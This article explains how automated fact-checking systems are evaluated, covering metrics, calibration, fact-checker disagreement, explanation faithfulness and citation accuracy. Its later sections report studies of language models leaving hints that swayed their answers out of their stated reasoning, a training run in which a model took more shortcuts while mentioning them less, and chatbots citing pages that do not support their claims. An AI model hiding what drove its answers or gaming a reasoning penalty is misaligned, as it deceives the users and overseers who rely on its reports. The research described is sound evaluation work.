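Old claims are a poor test of automated fact-checking because the answers may already be online. *ClaimCheck* (2025) introduced a system, built on a small language model, that judged 76.4% of real-world claims correctly while ignoring evidence published after each claim. GPT-4o with web search got 74.6% right, but it often found the fact-checks used as the test's answer key.

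Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, got around this by using claims less than 24 hours old. Their system, RealTiCheck, uses language models to search the web for news about a claim and decides whether the existing evidence supports it. They first tried it on standard research datasets, where it had a macro-F1 of 0.81. This is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so with two labels

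macro-F1 = ½ (F1 for "supported" + F1 for "not supported")

Averaging the F1 scores for each label stops a system from scoring well by ignoring the rarer label. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are unsupported and a program labels all 100 "not supported". The program is 80% accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 for that label and zero for the other, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

The choice of sources made a large difference on these datasets. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. Journalists who rated the system built by Altoe and colleagues were least satisfied with how it chose its sources, and these figures suggest their concern was justified.

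Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers, who checked 174 new claims over six days using the evidence available at the time. RealTiCheck labels a claim "supported" when a large enough share of the evidence supports it. With the threshold at 75%, its precision for "supported" was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of those labels. With the threshold at 25%, it missed fewer supported claims, and its F1 for "supported" was 0.83. Arya and colleagues suggest a stricter setting for routine work and one that misses less for high-stakes events.

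An F1 of 0.83 is hard to interpret because a program that calls every claim supported can get the same score. If *b* is the share of claims that are supported, that program has a precision of *b* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). With *b* at 71%, this is also 0.83. The system's precision of 0.88 is better evidence that it can distinguish supported claims from others, because the program's precision would be only 0.71.

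New claims often come with very little evidence, and a percentage doesn't show this. One supporting article out of one and 20 out of 20 both count as 100%, and the 20 may all repeat the same agency report. "Not supported" could mean either that the claim is false or that no reporter has covered it yet, a difference that matters to a fact-checker deciding what to investigate.

Some systems can decline to answer when they are unsure, which makes their accuracy harder to compare. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The 73% must cover only the claims it judged, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. That means it gave a correct verdict on about 42% of all claims and a wrong one on 15%. The older GPT-3.5 gave correct verdicts on 58% and wrong ones on 25%. A fact-checker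 who would investigate the unjudged claims anyway might well prefer GPT-4o because it makes fewer errors. Both models are now long out of date, but the same trade-off arises with any system that can decline to answer.

An early trial with journalists is now mainly of historical interest. In *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (Miranda, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019), 11 BBC journalists tried a system on 67 claims. The system retrieved 488 passages. The journalists judged 59% of them relevant and 58% correctly labelled as supporting the claim, refuting it or neither. The system's overall verdicts were right only 42% of the time, and its "refuted" verdicts only 26%. The journalists still found it helpful, presumably because of the passages.

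### Disagreement among professionals

All these tests treat a human verdict as the right answer, but fact-checkers don't always agree. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only one in ten of the statements had been checked by both. The two organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the range of "half true" or "mostly false".

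An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put their agreement at 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree 76% of the time. The draft described this kappa as much lower than what social scientists accept when they classify data.

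Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, reached a more positive conclusion from a larger sample. They matched 749 claims checked by Snopes with claims checked by PolitiFact, and about 70% of the pairs had identical ratings. The researchers read the other 228 pairs and judged only one to be a real contradiction. In 98 pairs, the ratings differed because the sites use different rating systems. Snopes, for example, has extra labels such as "scam" and "miscaptioned". In another 57, the claims were similar but differed in an important detail.

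In another 59 pairs, the sites focused on different things. Snopes rated as false a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. PolitiFact called it mostly false, because their salaries had not changed but their office budgets had gone up.

It seems fair not to count this kind of difference as an error, but tests of software usually do. If PolitiFact's ratings had been the answer key, Snopes would have scored about 70%. A program with the same score isn't necessarily as good as Snopes, because more of its mismatches may be real mistakes. Somebody has to read the mismatches to find out. In *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), developers who read their own system's errors found that they often coincided with ambiguous fact-checks or faulty data.

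Researchers can also separately score the claims on which fact-checkers were unanimous. On those claims, RealTiCheck's F1 for "supported" was 0.87. Some of its apparent errors on the other claims may therefore have been cases where no verdict would have satisfied every fact-checker.

### What each kind of explanation lets a fact-checker check

In the earlier invented example, a candidate claimed that her city had lost half its bus routes since 2019, but the registers showed a fall from 84 to 61. Software could explain a verdict of "false" in several ways.

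| Explanation | How software produces it | What a fact-checker could check |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words, such as "half" and "61" | It reads the model's internal weights, or removes words one at a time and records how much the score changes | Whether the words are in the source, but not whether they justify the verdict |
| A rule: "lost half" requires the new total to be at most 50% of the old one | A programmer writes the rule, or a program learns it from data | Whether the rule is sensible, and the sum: 61/84 is 73% |
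| A counterfactual: the verdict would be "true" if the claim said "a quarter" | It searches for a small change that alters the verdict | Whether the verdict really changes when she enters the new wording |
| A similar past case: a fact-check of the same claim by another politician | It compares the claim with a database of published fact-checks | Whether the claims match, and whether the old evidence is still current |
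| A written summary | It extracts sentences from documents, or a language model writes new ones | Whether each sentence matches its source, if it has one |

Unlike most explanations, a counterfactual is something the fact-checker can test on the system itself. If she changes "half" to "a quarter" and the verdict stays "false", the explanation was wrong. If the verdict changes, she has learned something about the program, but she still needs the registers to check the claim about the buses.

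A past fact-check is often the most useful kind of explanation, because someone has already done the research. *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021) points out that a match gives a journalist a credible reference and can save days of work. The system in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) retrieves the most similar fact-checks, uses a language model to discard the irrelevant ones and summarise the rest, and can then predict a verdict from them. A fact-checker can ignore that prediction and read the articles. This method doesn't help with claims that are really new, and a near match can mislead, as the developers of Squash found.

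Written summaries vary the most. A fact-checker can search the document for sentences that the software copied, but if a language model wrote its own, she has to judge whether they mean the same as the source. The summary may also have no connection with how anyone reached the verdict. Systems in the CheckThat! article-writing contest receive the professionals' verdict along with the evidence, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), so a system could write an excellent article without being able to reach the verdict itself.

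### How CLUE explains uncertainty

Sun and colleagues developed CLUE to explain a model's uncertainty. It highlights passages and summarizes in writing how the texts agree and conflict. To find the passages, it uses the part of the model's final layer that matters most to the answer, and measures how strongly that part connects each word in one text with each word in another. It groups strongly connected words into pairs of passages and scores each pair's importance by the average strength of its connections.

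For the windmill claim, CLUE might pair "without ever generating as much energy" with a sentence about badly placed windmills, labelled as agreeing, and with a sentence about how quickly turbines generate the energy used to build them, labelled as disagreeing. CLUE could then explain that the documents conflict because one of them is about badly placed windmills.

In one version of CLUE, the pairs go into the model's instructions. The other version also steers the model as it writes, by cutting the weight of all other words to 1% in 100 of the model's components.

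To test whether the explanations were faithful, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed:

Δ*u* = |*u*(original) − *u*(altered)|

They also recorded whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention a word that changed the uncertainty a lot than one that made no difference. The score is the correlation between whether the word was mentioned and Δ*u*. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that the explanations mention influential and irrelevant words equally often.

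With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was negative for all three models on both datasets, between −0.03 and −0.13, so the explanations were slightly more likely to mention the words that mattered less. With CLUE, every correlation was positive. This is an improvement, but even the highest correlation, 0.10, accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Even the best explanations mentioned fewer than half of the passage pairs that CLUE supplied.

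The 2026 experiment with the public found that explanations of uncertainty did not clearly change which verdicts people accepted. The faithfulness scores are another reason for fact-checkers to be careful with these explanations. A fact-checker can read two documents to confirm that they conflict, but she can't be confident that the conflict is why the model was unsure. CLUE also needs access to the model's weights, which companies don't provide for most commercial chatbots.

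### Stated reasons and actual causes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers often test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint must have influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

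In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times, or about 29% of the hinted runs. In those cases, the models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the hint that changed the answer was somebody's opinion, they mentioned it 53.9% of the time.

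Readers who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint. A keyword count found some acknowledgement of it in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Most users read the answer, and many products show only a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

These rates depend on the scoring method. Young had previously scored the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also used four-option academic questions, not claims in the news. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention in passing a hint that did not influence its answer, so searching for mentions of the hint can mislead.

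Fact-checkers disagree about how faithful an explanation needs to be, but the hint test gives all of them a reason to word their questions to chatbots neutrally. If a fact-checker asks a chatbot to check a video and says she suspects it is fake, her suspicion is a hint. The chatbot may repeat it as a verdict, with reasons that never mention the hint. Neutral wording is particularly important if she plans to treat the answer as a second opinion.

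Training can make omissions worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa of Google describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

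This was a small run that produced no released model, and its tasks were unrelated to fact-checking. But a company could easily make a similar mistake with a fact-checking tool. If it rewards the model for rationales that reviewers find careful and well sourced, the model may learn to write such rationales whether or not it did the checking they describe.

### Whether the cited sources support the answer

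Citations are easier to test, because anyone can open the cited page and compare it with the sentence that cites it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) automated this test for reports that 14 language models had written after searching the web. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts attributed to it.

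| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A fact-checker who clicked on a link would have seen a page about the right subject and noticed little wrong, even when the page didn't contain the fact. As the limit on searches and other actions rose from two to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the pages remained relevant.

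The method may exaggerate the problem. When a paragraph had one citation at the end, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, though the model may have meant it for only the last one. A language model graded the facts and counted any it was unsure about as unsupported. The sample also seems small. The researchers describe a set of 130 questions, but every success rate they report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, as if each model had answered only 30. Stronger models have come out since the study.

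Other tests give very different figures. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across several AI search and research products. It also found that 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's research tool had no support in any listed source. The method may partly explain this very high figure. The researchers excluded the roughly 15% of pages that were behind paywalls or would not load, so a statement that relied on one of them could count as unsupported. Their automatic grader also agreed only moderately with people. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

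Even with the better results, a fact-checker still has to open every source, as the American journalist interviewed in 2024 said she would. If each citation has a 94% chance of supporting its sentence and the errors are independent, all five citations in a short rationale will be sound 73% of the time. If the chance is 77%, all five will be sound only 27% of the time.

When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked about debated subjects in a way that implied one side was right, GPT-5's research mode gave only one side 54.7% of the time, and Microsoft's Copilot did so 94.8% of the time. Opening the sources would not reveal this fault, because an answer can have perfect citations and still leave out the evidence that the IFCN code requires a fact-checker to include.

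### Whether the scores are calibrated

Researchers usually test calibration, the match between a system's scores and how often it is right, by sorting verdicts into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |accuracyₖ − average scoreₖ|

Suppose a system scores 100 verdicts at about 90% and 70 are right, then scores another 100 at about 60% and 62 are right. The gaps are 20 points and 2 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages them, is 11 points. A newsroom should look at each group as well as the average, because its staff are most likely to accept verdicts scored near 90% without checking, and in this example those scores are far too high.

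The score's origin also matters. With an open model, software can compute a score from the probabilities of the candidate labels, as CLUE does, but with most commercial chatbots, users have to ask the model how confident it is. Sun and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that such answers are overconfident and unreliable. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" also often fail to match the model's actual uncertainty. A chatbot's statement that it is "90% confident" is therefore better treated as generated text than as a measurement of its uncertainty.

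A newsroom can correct a detector's scores for the mix of videos it receives. Suppose that the scores are calibrated on a test collection in which half the videos are fake. If fakes make up a share *b* of a newsroom's queue, and the fake and authentic videos otherwise resemble those in the test, a score *s* should be converted with

corrected odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *b*/(1 − *b*)

In a newsroom where one video in 20 is fake, a score of 90% really means a 32% chance that the video is fake, but a score of 99.9% falls only to 98%. Very high scores can therefore stay nearly correct after a large change in the mix of real and fake videos, but only if they were accurate to begin with, which is difficult to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of these verdicts are wrong, a tester would need about 3,000 of them with no errors. Heavily compressed videos, or fakes from a new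 generator, would also violate the assumption behind the formula.

### What can be checked without trusting the model

A fact-checker can check linked documents, quotations, calculations and logged searches without trusting the model, but not its account of why it preferred one source or how it weighed two that disagree. That account may still suggest where to look. A statement that the model found no evidence against its verdict needs particular care. The search history might show that it searched for "bus routes cut" but never for "bus routes added", and she can then run the missing search herself. Even if the history looks thorough, a document that no search engine can find could contradict the verdict.

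A detector's score without an explanation gives a fact-checker nothing to check about the video in front of her. She can run the detector on videos whose origin she already knows and count its mistakes, which would show how far to trust it on similar videos. To find out whether this video is fake, she would still need other evidence, such as the original footage, a watermark or an account from the person who filmed it.
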